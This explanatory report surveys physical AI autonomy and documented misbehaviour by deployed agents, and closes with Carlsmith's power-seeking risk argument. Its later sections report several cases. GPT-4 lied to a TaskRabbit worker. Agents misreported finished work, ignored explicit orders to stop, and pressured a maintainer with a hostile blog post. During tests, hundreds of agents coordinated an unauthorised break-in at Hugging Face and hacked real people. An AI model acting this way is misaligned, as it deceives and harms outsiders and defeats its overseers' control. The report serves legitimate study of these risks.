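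Other scientists questioned whether the A-Lab had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. The A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, which records how a powder scatters X-rays, and similar crystal structures can produce patterns that are hard to tell apart. In 2026, an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that the system's training data had included by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and found the evidence for four inconclusive. They also said that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

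The A-Lab's robots did mix, heat and measure the powders with little human help. *Physical AI* calls this workflow autonomy and distinguishes it from epistemic autonomy, the ability to produce claims that survive scrutiny. The A-Lab had a good deal of workflow autonomy, but it relied on people for much of the work needed to produce such claims.

### GPT-5 in a commercial biology laboratory

A more recent experiment gave a language model many more attempts. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a Ginkgo Bioworks robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) instead of inside living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much each mixture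 produced.

Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 mixtures four times and used the remaining wells for comparison samples.
2. A program rejected designs that the laboratory could not run, such as those with unavailable ingredients.
3. Ginkgo's software converted the accepted designs into commands. Machines dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured the glow, while robotic arms and a track moved the plates between them.
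4. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry with its interpretation and designed the next plates.

The laboratory completed six rounds in six months. By the paper's main count, it tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, though the paper elsewhere gives totals of 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates. Testing the 29,527 mixtures one after another, at 20 hours each, would have taken about 67 years. Robots can therefore make up for slow trials by running many at once if the trials are small enough, but this is much harder with something like a crop of tomatoes.

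The best recipe reduced the cost of the protein from $698 to $422 a gram, or 40 percent less than the previous record. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the protein it yields:

Previous record: $1,676 per litre / 2.4 grams per litre ≈ $698 per gram

Best recipe: $1,283 per litre / 3.04 grams per litre ≈ $422 per gram

The $1,283 is calculated from the other two figures. So a litre of the mixture became 23 percent cheaper and produced 27 percent more protein.

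GPT-5 was responsible for only part of this 40 percent saving. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90 percent of the cost of the earlier recipe, which was 30 percent lysate. The robotic workflow used 25 percent lysate in every well and about 40 percent less DNA. These amounts were standard settings of the workflow, so they reduced the cost per litre whatever GPT-5 chose. GPT-5's achievement was finding a combination of the other ingredients that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA.

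### The human part of the experiment

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. This describes the routine work, but they also report that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. The staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, in response to criticism in GPT-5's notes of inconsistent results in the first round. The staff also bought some of the ingredients GPT-5 suggested.

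Before the fourth round, the staff improved the lysate and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for data analysis, more detailed results and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then rose sharply, but because they made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

The researchers found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 had exceeded the permitted volume. On the other, it had made a mistake in converting units, and every well contained only two sugars. This low error rate reflects the reliability of the model and the checking program together, because the program had already removed many faulty designs. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some would fail.

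The record also comes from small tubes, which staff tested by hand. The best recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe produced 0.72 grams per litre in the plates, compared with about 0.25 for the previous record. When the researchers used one of the top recipes to make 12 other proteins, six were clearly visible in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that other proteins need further work and that people had to improve the protocols and handle the ingredients.

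Michael Jewett, whose group set the previous record, objected that the comparison was uneven. The robots had run about 30,000 experiments, while his students had run 1,231 by hand, he noted, according to 张 in the Chinese news report *AI杀入科学家“主场”！*. He wanted to know who would find the better recipe if both sides could use robots. To find out, Ginkgo planned a contest between Jewett and OpenAI's agents, then opened it to any scientist, with a start in mid-October 2026. Ginkgo's robots will test both sides' recipes, so the contest should reveal more about the model's contribution than the original comparison did.

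Other work addresses some of the tasks that Ginkgo's staff performed. ProtoPilot, described in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), writes detailed laboratory procedures and the code that runs them. It checks, for example, that each liquid is in the location the code specifies and that the machine can perform each command. Its developers tested it on 294 written tasks and on real experiments, including the assembly of a ring of DNA. Such a system could take over some of the programming that people did for GPT-5, though someone would still have to supply the equipment and materials.

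Newer models can also design more of the product. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. In von Neumann's terms, GPT-6.2 contributed to the description and a laboratory was the constructor.

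### Models that control robots

A robot in a kitchen has to locate a plate, grasp it and keep its balance, while a laboratory machine usually handles plates in known positions. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, divides the kitchen robot's work among three layers in its Helix 02 system (2026). The top layer interprets the scene and any spoken or written instruction, and chooses the next behaviour. The middle layer combines images, touch and the position of the body to set targets for every joint 200 times a second. The lowest layer turns these targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Cameras in the palms help when the hand hides an object from the camera in the head.

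This arrangement lets a slow, general model direct a body that needs very fast corrections. It does not show how often the robot succeeds or how long it can work without help. People also supply much of these robots' skill. Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed wheeled robot, learned to open cabinets and use a kitchen tap from demonstrations in which people operated it. Other systems improve by learning from the moments when a human supervisor takes over, so the supervisor is part of the method.

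*Butter-Bench* (2025), by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tested how well language models make a robot's high-level decisions. Several models were each connected to a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and asked to help deliver butter in an office, while the robot's own software handled the detailed steering. The models had to navigate to the kitchen, recognise which package probably contained the butter, notice when the person who wanted it had moved, and wait for that person to confirm taking it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of the tasks, compared with 95 percent for people controlling the same robot.

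The models had the most trouble with planning routes in several stages and with social steps such as waiting for confirmation. In one run, the robot's battery was low and it failed to connect to its charger. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote pages of increasingly theatrical text but didn't solve the problem. These models are now old, so the 40 percent is a poor estimate of what the systems of late 2026 could do. The test still shows that a model can do well on written questions but be much worse than a person at directing a simple robot.

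Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model could help people use a robot. Eight employees with no robotics expertise formed two teams of four, one with access to Claude and one without. Both teams had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with their own software. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team struggled with confusing and conflicting online instructions.

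Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball entirely by itself. Each group had only one team, so the difference in speed could also have been due to differences between the people on the teams. *Project Fetch* is therefore evidence that Claude made non-experts faster at programming a robot, but not that Claude could have done the job alone.

For anyone deciding whether to use a robot, the amount of remaining human work matters as much as its success rate. *Physical AI* recommends dividing all the costs over a period by the number of valid results:

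cost per valid result = (equipment + operation + assistance + maintenance + ruined material) / valid results

If a robot picks 10,000 good tomatoes a month, at a cost of £3,000 for the machine and £500 for human help, each tomato costs 35p. Suppose a new version damages fewer tomatoes but gets stuck more often, so it picks 9,000 and needs £1,000 of help. The cost per tomato rises to about 44p, even though a larger share of the robot's attempts succeed. Similarly, a household robot that completes 90 percent of its jobs but abandons the rest halfway may leave its owner with more trouble than it saved.

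### Acting through people

An agent without a body can ask someone else to do the physical work. GPT-5 did this in a limited way when it suggested new ingredients and Ginkgo's staff bought them. In an early safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 had a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher helped it use the website, so it did not carry out the whole plan independently, but it did deceive a stranger.

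In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and talked to customers through the office's messaging system. It could also ask people from Andon Labs to restock the shop for an hourly fee.

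The physical side of this worked fairly well because people bought and moved the goods, but the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It once told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

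Later in 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer Claude models, better tools for tracking costs, and added shops in New York and London. The shops mostly stopped losing money. Some of the improvement came from simple procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Claude still made poor decisions. After reports of theft, for example, it proposed hiring a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving away most of its inventory, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

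In these trials, people persuaded the agent more often than it persuaded them. The arrangement was also unusually favourable to the agent, because Andon Labs acted as both supplier and workforce, and its staff knew they were taking part in an experiment and could step in at any time. An agent that had to find its own workers would also need to check that they had done the job. A language model can confirm a payment from a bank record, but it needs a sensor or a second person to check a contractor's report that a pump is working.

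### Machines that build or repair machines

Software can design a robot quickly, but in one test people still had to build it. In *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023), Matthews and colleagues gave a program the task of designing a robot that could walk across a flat surface. The program began with a block that could not walk, simulated the block's movement, calculated how small changes to its shape would affect its speed, and revised the design. After ten attempts, which took 26 seconds on a laptop, it had a design for a three-legged robot that could walk. The researchers then made a mould, cast the body in silicone and supplied the air that moved it.

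Machines have also done some of the assembly. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder and colleagues at Columbia University used modules called Truss Links, which are bars that can lengthen or shorten themselves and attach to each other with magnets at their ends. A single link can crawl, and several can join into flat shapes and then fold into three-dimensional ones. In one demonstration, a robot made of six links in the shape of a tetrahedron, a type of pyramid, picked up another link and used it like a walking stick, which increased its downhill speed by more than 66 percent.

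Robots made of such modules can also discard a link that no longer works and attach a new one. This is physical repair and growth, but people manufactured every link, including its motors, battery and electronics, and a robot that ran out of links could not make another from metal and plastic. The experiment resembles von Neumann's machine floating among ready-made parts, except that each part here is already a small robot.

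Other robots cope with damage without replacing parts. *Physical AI* describes machines that build a model of their own body and change how they move after being damaged. A robot with a broken leg, for example, might learn to limp. This could keep it working until help arrived, but the leg would still be broken, and the robot would be less able to handle the next fault.

### Comparison with the needs of lasting independence

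The table compares these results with the five physical needs of a system that has to last without people.

| Need | Closest result | What people still provided |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | None | All the chips, computers and networks |
| Energy | A robot vacuum cleaner that could usually return to its charger | The charger and the electricity |
| Materials | The A-Lab's powders, and robots that add ready-made links | Ingredients, equipment and every link |
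| Repair | Replacing a dead link, or adapting to damage | Spare parts and most maintenance |
| Moving objects | Laboratory robots, humanoid robots and paid workers | Manufacture, preparation and help with exceptions |

The least progress has been in making computing hardware. None of these systems made a computer chip or any of the machines used to manufacture one. None generated its own electricity, or mined a raw material and turned it into a working component. The A-Lab came closest to producing materials, but it started with purified ingredients, and making a gram of powder is much simpler than making a component such as a motor.

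Combining the existing abilities in one system would also be difficult. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, a laboratory may be highly integrated but have machines that can do only a narrow range of physical tasks, or it may have dexterous robots that are hard to connect to an agent. Ginkgo's machines can dispense millionths of a litre but could not replace one of their own motors. A humanoid robot might eventually be able to replace the motor, but it would also need to diagnose the fault, obtain the part and recalibrate the machine.

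An agent with a reliable income could get around most of these gaps by hiring people. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, the shop lost about a fifth of its money in a month. The second phase mostly avoided such losses. Hiring people therefore currently looks like a shorter route to physical independence than building a self-sufficient machine, though Anthropic still provided the shop's premises and many of its customers.

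## What deployed agents have been observed to do

Most people who use an agent give it a short job and stay nearby. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes over about three months, ending in early January 2026.

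### How long people leave agents alone

The longest turns lengthened gradually instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the increase came not only from better models but also from regular users learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people went back to work after the holidays, so their length depends partly on who is using the product and for what.

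Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its records of its own staff using Claude offer some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Some of that improvement may have come from staff learning to give better instructions.

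Claude Code requires approval for each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it off completely in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to check fewer actions in advance and watch for problems instead. Their agents could therefore look less autonomous by the intervention rate described earlier, even though they ran more commands without individual approval.

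Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35 percent of the time. These pauses suggest that Claude sometimes recognises its own limits, as L3 on Mirsky's scale requires, but their frequency doesn't show whether they came at the right moments.

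Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls, many of them from agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and only 0.8 percent of the actions, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call from its context and sometimes inferred that a person was involved when nobody was. It may also have missed checks that customers' staff made where Anthropic couldn't see them. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, where approving each step takes more work.

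Claude also rated how independently each agent acted, from 1 to 10. The highest-rated kinds of work included routine checks on computer systems (8.0), cryptocurrency trading (7.7) and sending meeting reminders (7.6). Somebody probably set up the reminders, though, so a high rating is weak evidence of initiative.

### What sets a commercial agent to work

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. It grades each agent from L1 to L5 by the role left to its user. Chat assistants that wait for a new prompt after each set of actions were at L1 to L3. The five agents that click and type on websites reached L4 or L5, and two of them gave users no easy way to step in before the job ended.

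Agents on business platforms typically had less autonomy while being built than while running. An employee typically builds the agent at L1 or L2 by choosing its tools and the events that trigger it, and the finished agent can then run at L3 to L5. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a change in a customer database can start an agent that works in the background without approval. Such an agent might write to a customer at three in the morning, but this shows little initiative because an employee chose the trigger.

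The customer might not know that software wrote the message. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents disclose this by default. Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four others that act autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent at once.

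The index is based on public information and correspondence with developers, not tests, so an agent may have an undocumented off-switch. It includes only agents at L2 or above, so its levels do not describe AI products in general. Its clearest result may be how little developers publish. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

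### Who was posting on Moltbook

An agent that wakes on a timer can look much more independent if it has somewhere to post. On 28 January 2026, Moltbook opened as a forum similar to Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. Agents soon wrote about their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents on the forum, describes them as spontaneously developing governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days.

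Owners had several ways to influence their agents on Moltbook, so the agents' activity there is weaker evidence of initiative than unprompted activity would be. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services, and owners could describe an agent's personality in a text file. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the owner thereby determines what the agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses, though some owners leave more room than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent called AI-Noon, whose owner uses it for reminders of Islamic prayer times. On the forum it took on the personality of a Muslim jurist. The owner's purpose could have influenced all of the agent's posts even if nobody requested any particular one.

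People could also post directly. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that security researchers found the site's database unsecured and about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists found that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the agents' activity from their owners' by looking at timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, which it calls a heartbeat, and on Moltbook these were typically four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while an owner who tells it to post will interrupt the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

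CoV = *s*/*m*

Here *m* is the average gap and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps vary. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another leaves gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours. Both average 4 hours, but the first has a CoV of about 0.18 and the second about 1.44.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
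| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a human | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These are shares of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 agents in the data. Li also traced the origins of six phenomena that had attracted attention outside the forum, such as the religion and the manifestos. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one came from the platform's design, and one was mixed.

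Li was able to check the method when a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours. Owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those posting in the first six hours after the site returned, compared with 36.9 percent overall. This is good evidence that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an owner who quickly notices an outage hasn't necessarily told the agent what to write.

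Irregular timing can have other causes too. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent might wake early because someone mentioned it, or miss a turn because its owner's laptop was off. It might also check the forum and choose not to post. An agent that posted only when it had something to add would look irregular under Li's method, although this would arguably show more judgement than posting every four hours. Li's 54.8 percent therefore probably overestimates the share of agents whose owners directed their posts.

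Regular timing shows that a timer started the agent. The amount and speed of posting don't show whether agents acted on their own initiative either. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the most active account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that, when a post received any comments, the first usually arrived within a minute. Software almost certainly did most of this, but a person could have set it up to reply to everything. So researchers can say that much of Moltbook was automatic, but not what share of it the agents initiated.

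### OpenClaw agents under observation

*Agents of Chaos* examines agents running on OpenClaw more closely, because the researchers set up the agents themselves and saved their conversations. They gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory and permission to run any command on computers isolated from the researchers' own. The agents could also rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

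The software prompted each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. An agent with a long job could have added its next steps to that checklist and continued for days without help. The agents almost never did this and instead asked their owners for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Humans started most of the agents' actions and supplied most of the overall direction.

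This is partly because technical faults often stopped scheduled tasks from running. The researchers installed a better version of the software partway through the study but still did not see agents plan their own work this way without explicit instructions. The island agents were far more active, but they had been told they were curious, so the difference may be due more to the instructions than to what the models could do.

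The agents worked actively once they had a task. One spent hours setting up an email service, during which it compared providers, found suitable programs and corrected its own wrong assumptions. But setting up email generally required a lot of human help. More often, agents got stuck during installation, and the researchers had to fix the problem by hand or with a separate coding agent.

For two weeks, twenty researchers also tried to make the agents fail. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed private information and reported finishing work that they had not done. In a dispute over confidentiality, one agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program and did not reliably check whether the information was gone. Other attempts failed, including one to get an agent to help forge emails.

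The study was a deliberate search for weaknesses, so its eleven main cases show that these failures can happen but not how often. They also show that disobeying an owner is poor evidence of independence, because the agent may be following a stranger's orders instead.

### Counting incidents from public posts

The Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, which has UK government funding, searches X for users' posts showing evidence of AI systems misbehaving in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers intended. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes disobedience without concealment.

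Their procedure had four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word associated with scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than an ordinary mistake. Only 895 posts reached it.
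4. They merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the experts' combined judgement was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. This suggests that Claude applied the rules about as well as a person would. The posts themselves could still be false or misleading, since a screenshot can be fake or leave out an earlier instruction. Most of the evidence was also modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

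The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. It is tempting to conclude that agents became five times as likely to misbehave, but the number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = *N* × *p* × *q*

The number of incidents found on X is the product *N* × *p* × *q*, where *N* is the number of times people used an AI system, *p* is the share of those uses with an incident, and *q* is the share of incidents that someone noticed, posted on X and described in words that the search would find. We can't tell from the count alone which of the three changed. If use had doubled and people had become 2.45 times as likely to report an incident, the count would have risen 4.9-fold with no change in how often agents misbehaved.

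Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for changes in reporting. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general increased 1.3-fold. More talk about AI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but more use of AI might, because OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during those months. Anthropic later reported in a study that on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

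The count also misses many incidents. Employees may not be allowed to publish their conversations, and some users won't recognise misbehaviour. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. A hospital or a bank could have a serious problem that never appeared on X.

By late August, the Observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, some of which were among the earlier 698. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 for July, almost double the number in June. But the first study had counted 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. If the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen by roughly half in the spring before rising again, so the longer record doesn't show steady growth.

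Individual cases can be informative even without a rate. In one, an agent named JARVIS had too much work, so it created and deployed a second agent, VISION, without asking for approval. If the report is accurate, JARVIS created VISION on its own initiative, but to do work it already had. Eastern Eye describes an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its user the place. The agent later apologised but could not restore the stranger's position. The user wanted to attend the class but apparently did not know how the agent had arranged it.

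Many of the worst losses may have been mistakes. A Google coding agent that was supposed to clear temporary files deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a misunderstanding could explain such cases just as well as scheming.

### A rejected change and a hostile blog post

The Observatory's highest-scoring incident concerned matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent proposed a change to its code, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

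An owner had set up the agent, presumably in part to contribute code, but the agent apparently came up with the public attack itself. The owner later published the agent's system prompt, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that nobody had designed the prompt to cause this kind of behaviour. They interpret the post as an attempt to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. If they are right, the agent used an unapproved means to pursue a goal it had been given. The case involved only one agent, so it provides no evidence about coordination.

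The published prompt may not show which instructions the agent was following at the time. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents can sometimes edit the file that describes their personality, and cites Shambaugh's account in connection with agents that drifted into hostile behaviour. If an agent adds "defend your work" to its file one week and attacks a critic the next, its owner's original instructions explain less of what it did. Researchers would need every earlier version of the file to tell where the hostility came from.

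### The break-ins of summer 2026

The largest known case of agents working together without permission took place in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the incident as evidence that loss of control has begun in practice.

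OpenAI had set the goal of doing well in the test, but the agents themselves started an unauthorised message board and the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, a Romanian news report based on one in The Guardian, adds that the agents celebrated their successes with messages such as "BOOM!" and "Whoa!".

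This is strong evidence that hundreds of agents can share what they learn and work on a common project that no person organised. The celebrations are much weaker evidence of a common purpose, because language models learn from text in which people celebrate this way. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but that number alone is not enough to tell whether they declined, never saw the relevant messages or ran out of time.

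Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, writes that the system was trying to ace its test by breaking into the server of the company that stored the answers. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring program worked, not in stealing the answers. METR's account deserves more weight because its investigators examined the agents' reasoning and behaviour. In both accounts, the attack was connected to the test OpenAI had given the agents.

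Other companies' models also reached real targets during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured. One of the models, Mythos 5, also made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. People had asked the models to hack, but the models attacked organisations that had never agreed to take part. Mythos 5 built a means of attack, but the breaches alone do not show that the models had a purpose beyond the test.

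In August the UK AI Security Institute found what it called a "serious incident". According to Știrile ProTV, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran a hacking campaign against real people during a cybersecurity test. The testers set the general goal of the exercise, but the models extended it to people outside the test. Models from two companies did this, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one developer's training but does not establish that the models co-operated.

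Newport also mentions a Meta agent that gained unauthorised access to servers through another company's service. In all these tests, developers or evaluators were recording what the agents did, which is much closer supervision than a typical user provides. Even so, Știrile ProTV reports that OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of uncontrolled behaviour several weeks before the July attack. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), Verma argues that the laboratories quickly restricted their agents after the summer but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace.

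### Whether any of the goals were the agents' own

A goal that someone gave the agent can explain nearly all of these cases. The gym agent's goal was to get its user into the class, the matplotlib agent's was to get its code accepted, and the goal of the agents at Hugging Face was to do well in a test. They did not have permission for the methods they used. Russell and Norvig's dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner also behaves strangely because it is pursuing a goal it was given. On this reading, the agents showed a great deal of initiative but no goals of their own choosing.

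Some evidence also supports the other reading. An agent that joined the attack after reading the message board was following a plan from other agents, not from OpenAI. An agent can also keep studying how a scoring program works after this has stopped helping its score. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found many coding agents that tried to deploy code after their users had explicitly forbidden it. They suggest that these models may have acquired an implicit goal of coding in training, which the models pursue even when it conflicts with their instructions.

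The first reading currently has better support, because it needs fewer assumptions and fits the details of most cases. A plan that one agent gets from another can still serve the goal a person gave them both. The coding agents are harder to explain this way, but models are told to "finish the job" often enough that one might put that instruction ahead of a prohibition without separately wanting to code.

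Experiments could distinguish the two readings better than more incident reports, because in a real incident the suspected goal and the assigned one would usually lead to the same action. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting connections suggests two such experiments. In one, researchers could repeat the July test in a sealed simulation, tell the agents that their scores were final and see whether they still tried to find out how the scoring worked. In the other, they could give a coding agent a problem best solved without writing code. If the agent understood this and wrote code anyway, the assigned goal would not explain its behaviour.

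The answer would affect what developers should do. If an agent is only choosing bad means, a better-designed test or a clearer rule might be enough, whereas correcting a goal acquired in training would probably require changing the training. But clear rules do not always work, even for simple tasks. In one of the Observatory's cases, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop.

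## Expert judgements of the danger and the timing

No experiment can settle whether highly independent AI systems would cause a catastrophe, so any answer rests largely on argument and judgement. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises, so readers can more easily see which ones they doubt.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties:

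- *Advanced capability*. The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*. It makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*. Its model of the world is reasonably accurate about what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

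The greenhouse software would have some strategic awareness if it understood that access to the grower's bank account would let it buy better pumps, and that the grower could withdraw that access. None of the properties requires the software to choose its own goal, so the goal of growing tomatoes could be enough.

The table gives Carlsmith's probabilities as *AI probability trees* lists them. According to that summary, he no longer fully endorses them. Each probability assumes all the earlier premises are true.

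| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion in damage) | 65% |
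| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential, which makes it an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives his overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called this 5 percent estimate "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. The original estimate is very sensitive to the less certain premises. Changing only the two 40 percent figures to 60 percent would raise it from 5 percent to about 12 percent.

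AI systems might be expected to seek power because power helps with almost any objective. The danger would also differ from that of most accidents, such as nuclear contamination, because a power-seeking AI could plan ways to avoid being contained. Carlsmith is more cautious about a popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species, because chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can control much of how they build AI.

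*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that dividing the question into premises makes estimates of the risk too low. It says the estimate should cover the chance that any developer deploys a dangerous system, but readers tend to imagine only one such system. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40 percent. The review also cites Nate Soares, an AI risk researcher, on why people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who gave each of six premises at most 90 percent could not put the overall risk above about 53 percent.

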